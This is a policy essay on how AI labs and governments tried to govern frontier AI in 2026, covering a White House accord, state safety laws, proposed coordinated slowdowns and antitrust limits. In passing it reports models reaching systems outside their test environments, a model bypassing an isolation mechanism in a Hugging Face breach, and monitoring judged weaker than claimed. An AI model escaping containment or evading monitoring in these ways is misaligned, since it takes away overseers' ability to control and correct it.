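A person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to worries about a risk by creating a new institution, which may not solve the problem. The three labs now planning another body were among the Forum's founders, who had announced it three years earlier with similar aims.

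### The accord of September 29

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence has more members than the planned authority but is much less detailed. President Trump signed it with Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Elon Musk of xAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. Trump had just ordered federal agencies to call AI "super intelligence". He published the accord on his social network, Truth Social, as one page of text and one of signatures. Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), which reproduces much of the wording, gives the accord's formal title as "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities".

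Each company agreed to four layers of control and audit:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, particularly in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. They should also keep it from hacking or entering other systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
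4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company deals with what they find.

The wording on hacking clearly came from recent disclosures by Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Mascellino notes that all three had reported incidents in which models reached systems outside their test environments.

The third layer is the most useful in principle, but the auditor assesses whether controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what they are intended to do. A lab with weak controls could pass if they worked as designed. The auditors of Responsible Care worked under a similar limit. The auditor also reports to the company's board, so the public may never learn of a failure. None of the four layers limits how fast a company develops AI or sets conditions under which it must stop.

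The leading labs would have to change little to comply. Deutscher (2026) reports in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* that the six companies had already adopted several of the measures. But these measures did not always work. OpenAI disclosed in August that the model behind a breach of Hugging Face, a site that hosts open-source AI, had bypassed a mechanism meant to isolate it from the web.

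The accord could still change how companies that had done less act. xAI does not belong to the Frontier Model Forum, and neither xAI nor Meta is among the three labs planning the authority. Both have now promised to undergo outside audits and to meet regularly with their rivals about updated safety standards. Involving two such capable companies has some value even if the first promises are weak.

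The agreement has no legal force of its own. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. A company that ignored the accord would face no penalty under it, though one that advertised an independent audit it had never commissioned might break consumer law against false claims.

The signers disagree about what comes next. According to the text, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were "accepting responsibility". Legislators who agree with Amodei can use the accord as a first draft of a law, while those who agree with Sacks have less reason to write one.

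Trump's opposition to new AI rules cannot have depended on the accord, because he had rejected them before anyone signed it. In mid-September he dismissed warnings about AI as "hoaxes" and posted that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. In the forestalling model, an industry doesn't need to offer anything if a law is unlikely enough to pass. If the companies were trying to forestall legislation, it was more likely legislation in the states or in the Congress that meets in January 2027. The companies also had simpler reasons to sign. Few chief executives would want to refuse a president who had invited them to the White House, and Anthropic and OpenAI were both seeking money from investors that week.

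### The case for private standards

Critics of self-regulation usually compare it with a competent public agency. Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, argues that the United States can't have one at present. He writes that the Supreme Court's June 2026 decision in *Trump v. Slaughter* left every federal agency except the Federal Reserve answerable to the White House, so a president could dismiss the head of a new AI agency at will. He applies this objection to three otherwise very different proposals: the Treasury's watchdog, Senator John Thune's proposed office that could block a model's release, and Senator Bernie Sanders's pause until a new cabinet agency exists.

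Gadinis does not think the labs can be left to check themselves. He cites serious internal work, including a Microsoft review process that has handled more than 1,900 sensitive cases since 2019, but says no independent party confirms that companies follow their procedures. He notes that California had begun to register inspectors but that they still had no written standard to inspect against. He proposes that an independent private board write that standard and outside auditors apply it.

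His model is accounting. In 1973, accountants' professional bodies set up a committee to write international standards, and "for a quarter century it was a club". In 2001 a new structure separated the board from the industry that paid for it. Board members worked full time, gave up their ties to firms and drew salaries from a foundation they did not control. Public regulators later gained a veto over appointments. More than 140 jurisdictions now require companies to use the standards.

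This precedent suggests that a private standard can eventually serve the public, but the change took 28 years. By Gadinis's own account, it happened because the SEC refused to recognize the committee's rules until the committee reformed. A government that treats self-policing as sufficient gives the AI labs no such reason to give up control. If presidents can now direct the SEC as well, it is less clear who could apply that pressure today. California might, by refusing to recognize auditors who use a standard the labs control.

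Timing is a better argument for starting privately, because the companies could open their authority within months, while Congress had made little progress before the November elections. Private standards might therefore be the only national ones in place when the next generation of models arrives. That is a reason to build them, but it doesn't mean Congress should wait to see how they work.

### Three states that legislated anyway

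Voluntary commitments did not stop California, New York and Illinois from passing laws.

| Law | Signed | In force | Main duties of the largest developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | September 2025 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers |
| New York's RAISE Act | December 2025 | January 2027 | Publish a safety framework and report serious incidents within 72 hours |
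| Illinois's SB 315 | July 2026 | January 2027 | Similar duties, plus an independent audit every year from 2028 |

California's legislature had first passed a stronger bill, SB 1047, in 2024. It would have required developers of the largest models to take reasonable care against catastrophic harm and allowed the state to sue them. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Anthropic asked for changes and then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill.

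SB 53 required less, and legislators removed its outside audit requirement before the final vote. The labs used their voluntary work to argue for different outcomes. Anthropic endorsed the bill, saying it would formalize what the leading labs already did and stop competition from eroding it. OpenAI wrote to Newsom in August 2025 asking California to treat a lab as compliant if it had signed the European Union's code of practice or had a safety agreement with the federal government. Both were voluntary, so OpenAI was asking California to accept voluntary commitments in place of state rules. California did not grant this general exemption, though the final law lets the state accept an equivalent federal standard for reporting incidents.

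The RAISE Act also became milder. The version New York's legislature passed in June 2025 barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed the ban, cut the maximum fine for a first violation to $1 million, and brought the act close to California's law. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the revised act while asking for a federal law.

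The labs' frameworks had shaped California's law, which then gave Hochul a milder text to copy. This is the best evidence from the three states that voluntary standards can weaken legislation, but it isn't conclusive, because governors also worry about losing investment and companies were lobbying them directly.

Some of the people who signed the accord have paid to influence who writes these laws. Brockman and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz are major funders of Leading the Future, a political group that opposes separate rules in each state. It made Alex Bores, the RAISE Act's sponsor in the state assembly, its first target when he ran for Congress. Brockman gave the money personally, so his donation does not necessarily reflect OpenAI's position. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports AI safeguards, so labs that cooperate on standards can evidently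 oppose each other in politics.

Illinois went further than the other two states. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes its SB 315 as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, the kind of provision California had dropped. By then the labs had been making voluntary commitments for three years.

In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, published on June 2, OpenAI called for "reverse federalism", in which Congress would write recent and pending state laws into a national framework. Khan (2026), in *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, points out that the proposal arrived as Washington was looking for an approach, in the same week that Sam Altman met congressional leaders. Two members of the House, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, had also drafted a bipartisan AI bill. By supplying a complete framework at that moment, OpenAI was trying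 to shape a law rather than prevent one.

### The threat of federal preemption

A federal law could override all three state laws, but neither the accord nor a private standard can. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and told his advisers to draft legislation overriding those that conflict with his policy. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the state laws remain in force unless a court or Congress acts. The White House (2026) later proposed a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had not enacted by July 2026.

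SB 53 was already in force by then. The other two laws take effect in January 2027, so Congress could displace them before their regulators had handled many cases. Illinois's audit requirement is the most vulnerable, because a federal law based on what the three states have in common would omit it. A federal law based on the accord would include outside audits, but it could be weaker than the Illinois law if the findings went only to a company's own board.

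The accord might help supporters of preemption by letting them argue that the leading companies already follow one national standard. OpenAI's approach could have a milder version of the same effect. If Congress adopted the states' existing rules and barred states from passing stricter ones, the rules would protect people nationwide, but states could no longer add to them as Illinois had just done.

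### What the timing can settle

The pact signed on September 29 came too late to stall the draft order, which had already failed, or to soften the state law, which was signed in July. The plan for the Standards Authority is also too recent to have done either. The older pledges and safety frameworks could have influenced all of these decisions.

The states and Congress saw the same pledges, so the pledges alone can't explain why three states legislated and Congress did not. A more obvious difference is that the president opposed new rules, while all three governors were willing to sign some. This comparison can't rule out that the pledges had a smaller effect that was the same everywhere. Without them, California might have kept its audits even if Congress had still done nothing.

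The summer's incidents also increased both cooperation and the demand for law, so private documents would be better evidence of the labs' motives than the timing of events. No document has emerged from the AI labs like the planning document that revealed British tobacco companies' motives. The closest evidence is the White House's reported instruction that the three companies agree among themselves first. That report relies on unnamed sources, and it shows officials postponing a decision but doesn't show that the labs wanted them to.

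A bill to write the accord's four layers into law would be a more direct test. The signers have promised to carry out these measures whether or not the law requires it, so a narrow bill should add little burden beyond the risk of penalties if they stop. A company that opposed it would have to explain why it wanted to remain free to stop without penalty.

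## Attempts to agree on a slower pace and the limits set by competition law

Neither the White House accord nor the plan for a Standards Authority limits how fast a company may develop AI. In the autumn of 2026 the heads of the leading labs began to discuss such limits in public, and OpenAI and Anthropic each held back some of their own work. By early December the labs had not announced any agreed limit. One obstacle is competition law. A company may slow down on its own, but American courts are suspicious of agreements between competitors to do so.

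### Amodei's plan and the argument about leading

A design for a joint pause had existed for three years. In *Coordinated Pausing*, Alaga and Schuett (2023) proposed that developers test their models for dangerous abilities. If a model failed, its developer would pause certain work, and other developers, once told of the failure, would pause related work. They would resume only after adding precautions and meeting safety thresholds. In the simplest of the four versions, only public pressure would enforce the scheme.

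Amodei's September essay has three steps, which need not come in strict order:

1. Every frontier lab admits embedded evaluators, who examine how it trains its models as well as the finished models, and report incidents.
2. Labs in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on pace.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

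Anthropic committed itself to the first step at once. The second depends on its rivals and the third on China.

Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about deception or cheating, and that current models are much better for studying these behaviors. He believes that if slowing down gained even an extra year or two before AI reached critical abilities, researchers could use the time to greatly reduce the risk of a serious failure.

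Amodei's "Race to the Top" gives Anthropic a reason to stay near the front, since he thinks a leading company has more influence on the others. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that a company that races towards superintelligence in order to spread good practices draws its rivals into the race for superintelligence as well as the race to improve practices. He adds that, by Amodei's account, a company in second place can still get others to improve their practices. Anthropic could then give up some of its lead and keep some of its influence.

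On November 18, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, released a much blunter criticism, a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". According to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026), the signers accused the company of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organizers also cited its February decision to drop its pause commitment. They counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week, from both safety researchers and people who want AI to advance faster, so the signers probably agree on little else.

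Amodei's second essay, published twelve days later, defends Anthropic's overall strategy. He concedes many mistakes but says the company has often given up revenue or a large part of its lead to act on its mission. If true, that would answer the charge of insincerity, but not the harder question of whether the field would be moving more slowly without Anthropic.

### Who slowed down

Companies and officials delayed several pieces of frontier work in 2026, but none of the delays came from an agreement between labs.

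| When | Who decided | What they held back |
|---|---|---|
| June and July | The US government | Access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the full release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 |
| August | OpenAI | Some reinforcement learning, for two weeks |
| September 20 to October 1 | OpenAI | Training and evaluation of its most capable models |
| November to January | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model |
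| From November 30 | Anthropic | Use of each new frontier model in capabilities research, for 14 days |

The government's restrictions had little to do with pacing. Fortune (2026) reported in July that Anthropic had suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls. Officials then made OpenAI delay GPT-5.6 and release it in restricted tiers because its abilities resembled those of the Anthropic models. These orders limited access to products, but the labs could presumably continue their research.

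OpenAI's September pause was a response to a fault in which a research model gained limited internet access, the company explained in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). OpenAI now trains frontier models without live internet access and can stop a job's output within 35 seconds. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman later wrote that the pause came "at a real competitive cost to OpenAI". Even so, a purely self-interested lab would have a reason to stop work until it could contain its own models.

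Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that Anthropic wanted time to protect its model weights better and improve alignment, and that it moved more than 100 technical employees from frontier development to safety projects and related work. No incident prompted the delay. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" because leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart.

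This is better evidence of restraint than a pledge, since transferring staff takes them away from other work and signing a pledge doesn't. It also counts against the idea that every lab will always race unless its rivals stop. But Anthropic didn't make the delay conditional on anything OpenAI or Google did, so it is weak evidence that assurance slows a race. The endorsements Amodei received from rival executives in September may have made Anthropic more willing to wait, but outsiders can't check this.

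### How much time the delays buy

The AI Futures Project estimated the effect of a delay with a forecasting model of how AI research speeds up as AI does more of the work. It compared the dates at which AI reaches certain milestones with and without the delay, and took the median result across a wide range of assumptions. Lifland estimates that the pretraining delay would push the milestones back by 2 to 3 days, and that waiting periods, during which a lab may not use a new model to develop the next one, would push them back much further.

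| Waiting period | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI can automate nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

A simple calculation, separate from the project's own method, shows how a six-week delay can set Anthropic's research back by only a few days. The research continues during the delay, just without the extra help the new model would have given. If that model would have made researchers 6 percent more productive, they lose 0.06 × 42, or about 2.5 days of work, by going without it for 42 days.

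A waiting period has a larger effect because it applies to each new model, and each delayed model would have helped build the next. The 14-day estimate assumes the rule stays in force throughout the period of rapid progress, but Anthropic adopted it as an experiment. The longer period would have to start in January 2027 and cover every small improvement, which Lifland calls a generous assumption.

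Nobody can yet check these forecasts against events, but they would have to be wrong by a factor of more than a hundred for the pretraining delay alone to gain the year Amodei hopes for. Lifland thinks even a year or two would be too little. He expects that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, which the United States could not sustain without an agreement with China.

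Measurements of AI progress suggest that it is accelerating. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, METR (2026) tracked the length of tasks that a model completes half the time, measured by the hours a skilled person would need. That length has been doubling about every 3.6 months, from roughly an hour in March 2025 to as much as 27 hours on METR's newer tasks. At that rate, it grows by about 30 percent in six weeks.

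In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), METR analyzed OpenAI's record of its models' error in predicting text before later training. That error had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025, though standard scaling laws would suggest a slowdown.

The field sped up despite the joint test, the Frontier Model Forum and the pledges, though nobody has measured how fast it would have moved without them. METR's figures come too early to show the effect of the autumn's pauses, because METR published both analyses in November and they mostly cover models the labs had already trained.

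### A ceiling measured by text prediction

In June, OpenAI wrote that democratic governments, "not private companies acting alone", must determine the rules for AI, as quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Anthropic wrote the same week that the world should have the option to slow down or pause. By October, Altman was explaining to employees three pacing proposals the industry had discussed, according to The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem*.

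OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki then suggested that labs use perplexity as a shared measure (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). A week later, his colleagues Altman and Brockman asked labs to agree on limits and to have safeguards in place before each step beyond them (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

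Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next fragment of a text it hasn't seen. At a perplexity of 2, the model is on average as uncertain as someone choosing between two equally likely options. Researchers usually quote its logarithm, called loss. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), OpenAI's loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.76 when its models began to solve open mathematical problems. Assuming these are natural logarithms, perplexity fell from about 2.7 to 2.1. Under Pachocki's plan, labs would stay below a first limit until their monitoring of AI behavior had reached a concrete milestone.

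A measure like this is useful because a lab can calculate it before finishing a model. Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, where he published Anthropic's own figures and offered to collaborate. But he argued that perplexity is easy to game and misses much of what makes a model capable.

Each lab measures loss on its own private code, so a loss of 0.76 at OpenAI isn't equivalent to 0.76 at Anthropic. The Rupture Brief also reports Kaplan's comparison of GPT-4o and o1, two OpenAI models that both have a loss near 0.904 but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's capability index. The difference in scores comes from later training, especially reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for outputs that score well. If labs capped only pretraining, Kaplan expects they would do more reinforcement learning, which he thinks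 may be more dangerous.

The first objection has a fairly simple remedy, since an outside evaluator could test every lab's model on the same secret text. The second is more serious, because a ceiling would also need a test of the finished model, and labs would again argue about which abilities are dangerous. Lifland expects such arguments to be unavoidable and prefers to cap the computing power that labs use for AI research. Computing power is easier to count, though a lab could still mislabel what it used the computing power for.

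Kaplan's reply dealt with how a limit would fail, whereas competitors that were only making gestures might have left the measure vague. This suggests that at least some people at both companies want a limit that works. But each lab would still be assessing itself. Neither OpenAI essay names an outside verifier, though Kaplan's post includes embedded evaluators.

### What evaluators inside a lab can see

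Amodei says Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators. METR's *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published in October, offers evidence of what such access can reveal. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low. METR's best guess was that this was right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do such harm, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training.

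METR called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. METR had also seen examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, which led it to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

A rival reading the public report would therefore have been too optimistic, and METR used its access to correct the error. The review also shows that an evaluator can publish an unflattering judgment of a lab that gives it access. METR could not require any change, however. Its main reason for agreeing with Anthropic will weaken as the models improve, so the same safeguards could deserve a worse verdict a year later.

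Evaluators depend on employees being willing to talk to them, and a dispute at OpenAI has made that willingness less certain. On October 9 the company announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The Associated Press (2026) reported both sides in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. OpenAI said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that an investigation had found the researchers broke its policies on sensitive information.

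The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the researchers said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement.

The public record doesn't settle which account is right. A lab can have good reasons to control who shares its secrets, even with an evaluator it trusts. But an employee who can't tell which conversations with evaluators are allowed may avoid them all, and an evaluator would then learn mostly what managers chose to show. Written rules on what staff may tell evaluators, agreed before any dispute, would protect both the lab and the evaluator better than a general promise of access.

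### Why courts distrust agreements to slow down

Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn a few kinds, such as price fixing, without asking whether a particular agreement did some good. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", examining the companies' market power and the agreement's effects on competition.

Hovenkamp (2026), in *Antitrust and AI's Threat to Humanity*, thinks a private, "naked" agreement to restrain AI innovation is unlikely to work. A naked agreement only restricts competition and isn't part of a larger joint project. He reasons that competitors would choose the most profitable pace, which would almost certainly be much slower than the best pace for the public. He also notes that courts have not generally supported such agreements, although a powerful enough threat might change their minds.

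Even if AI labs are moving too fast, as is usually feared, an agreement to slow down could also cause harm. Companies could use it to save money on research and keep their prices up without doing any more safety work. Hovenkamp cites a 1969 case in which the US government accused American carmakers of using their joint work on exhaust pollution to delay pollution controls. The carmakers settled without admitting it.

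Competition law may prohibit an agreement even if its motive is safety. In *National Society of Professional Engineers* (1978), the engineers' society defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe structures, and the Supreme Court rejected the defense. One of the competition experts surveyed for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) argued that this decision may prevent courts from weighing safety against lost competition. If so, labs would have to show that their agreement helped competition, for example by making products more reliable, even if they had agreed to pause in order to prevent a catastrophe.

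Courts are much more lenient toward genuine standards. About 600 private organizations set standards in the United States, according to Hovenkamp, and courts usually defer to their expertise. To win, a challenger must show that the organization has market power and that its standard limits competition on price or quality. An organization that covers a whole industry usually has market power, so most cases depend on whether the standard limits competition.

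In *Eliason*, a maker of commercial refrigerators sued after a standards body rejected its design. The maker had to show either discrimination or conduct that was "manifestly anticompetitive and unreasonable", and it lost because it showed neither. Members of a standards body may even agree not to use a product that the body has found unsafe.

The *Allied Tube* case shows the limit of this tolerance. The National Fire Protection Association writes model electrical rules that many governments adopt. When it considered approving plastic conduit, the tubing that protects electrical wires, makers of steel conduit recruited 230 people to join and vote against the proposal. It failed by 394 votes to 390. In 1988 the Supreme Court ruled that the steel companies could be liable under competition law. The association later approved plastic conduit, which builders now use widely.

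If an AI standards body rejected open models without regard to merit, their developers could be in the same position as the plastic conduit makers. The labs would be safer, legally and otherwise, if independent experts did the voting and published their reasons. A rule requiring a company to fix a specific danger before release would also be easier to defend than one requiring every company to wait six months.

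### A lawsuit built from public statements

Four consumers have already sued over the September discussions. In *Buist v. Anthropic*, filed on September 18, they accuse Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, of agreeing to improve their products more slowly. They want an injunction and triple damages, according to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026). If, for example, a court found that slower improvement had cost 10 million subscribers $1 a month each for a year, tripling would raise the damages from $120 million to $360 million.

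The plaintiffs argue that the companies made the agreement in public, with Amodei's essay as the offer and the other executives' replies as acceptance. They have no leaked emails or secret minutes. Amodei had written that some safety conversations would need a narrow waiver from competition law, which the plaintiffs present as proof that the labs knew the legal risk. Altman said two days later that OpenAI would not wait for a waiver, which they present as proof of intent.

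The plaintiffs object that the labs chose "collective restraint" over individual responsibility. They don't claim that the safety concerns are fake, and according to Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, they don't object to a company slowing down by itself.

The case has an obvious weakness because several executives can praise an idea without agreeing to carry it out. The plaintiffs may also struggle to show any harm. METR's measurements, which show faster progress and no sign of a joint slowdown, would help the labs here. But relying on them would make it harder for the labs to get the credit they also want for slowing development.

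Even an unsuccessful suit could discourage labs from making explicit promises to each other, which is the most useful kind of conversation. In the Amsterdam experiment, people cooperated far more often when they could make such promises. But if a lab promised to slow down provided a competitor did the same, a plaintiff would quote that promise as evidence of an agreement. Labs could still watch one another and adjust their own pace, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model, but with less reassurance.

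### Whether the labs need an exemption

OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, told reporters on September 15 that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google needed no antitrust waiver to coordinate on safety, and compared their work to cooperation between airlines, according to Claims Journal. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, also thinks existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

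Lehane's answer doesn't really contradict Amodei, who sought help with certain conversations and with limits on pace. Airlines that share information about a faulty engine part face much less risk under competition law than airlines that agree to fly fewer planes. Lehane's answer is convincing for joint tests and incident reports, but less so for the shared capability limits that OpenAI itself proposed two months later.

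Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, points out that legal uncertainty may also deter labs from cooperating, even if their fear of prosecution is unfounded, and that Anthropic asked regulators for guidance in 2024. He suggests guidance or legislation modeled on existing rules for joint research and information sharing. Most of the experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's survey also wanted guidance and opposed a formal exemption. One recalled a "long history" of industries writing anticompetitive standards in the name of safety.

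Officials have been hostile to anything broader. Federal Trade Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson said that "all of my alarm bells go off" when companies ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption together, because regulation can keep out new competitors. *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026) notes that he was giving a personal opinion. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies had approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the companies' request "a ruse".

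Suspicion of exemptions from competition law has some basis, because a broad exemption would protect the labs whether or not they used the time for safety. The public would have given up a legal protection in return for a promise. Lawmakers could instead limit the exemption to agreements that independent evaluators had checked and that ended on a fixed date.

### What legislation could change

| Form of cooperation | Likely effect on pace | Treatment under competition law |
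|---|---|---|
| Joint tests and shared incident reports | Small | Courts generally look at the effects |
| A safety standard that any lab can meet by doing the work | Depends on how long the work takes | Courts generally look at the effects |
| An agreed waiting period or ceiling | Potentially large | Suspect, unless it is part of a genuine safety standard |
| A waiting period required by federal law | Potentially large | Labs don't need to agree on anything |

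The kinds of cooperation most likely to slow a race are therefore mostly the hardest to make lawful, though the second row is a partial exception. If labs agreed not to train beyond a certain capability until they could show adequate monitoring, a court might accept the rule as a real standard. OpenAI's proposal has roughly this form. Such a rule would be harder to defend if the labs defined the monitoring milestone so vaguely that the rule simply limited output.

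Guidance from the Justice Department or the Federal Trade Commission would reduce the risk of a government case, but only Congress can stop private suits like *Buist*. Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff have proposed a narrow exemption for sharing information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to steal data. Claims Journal reported in September that lawmakers had added it to the annual defense bill. The exemption would protect the kind of information sharing that the Frontier Model Forum already runs but, as described, would not cover an agreement on pace.

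A law that set the pace directly would avoid the problem. In his second essay, Amodei outlined a federal law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators. It would also require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model could help build its successors, and let the government block models that posed an unacceptable risk. He wants states to remain free to go further in most areas and companies to remain liable for harm they cause carelessly. Those two conditions make it hard to dismiss the proposal as an attempt to replace strict state laws with a weak federal one.

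Such a law would also reassure each lab about its rivals, because all would face the same rule and penalty. But Congress was unlikely to pass any of the AI proposals before the end of 2026, and President Trump opposed new limits. An American law also couldn't govern training in China, and Amodei estimates that Chinese models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months behind American ones. If the United States slowed by more than that without an agreement with China, Chinese labs could take the lead.
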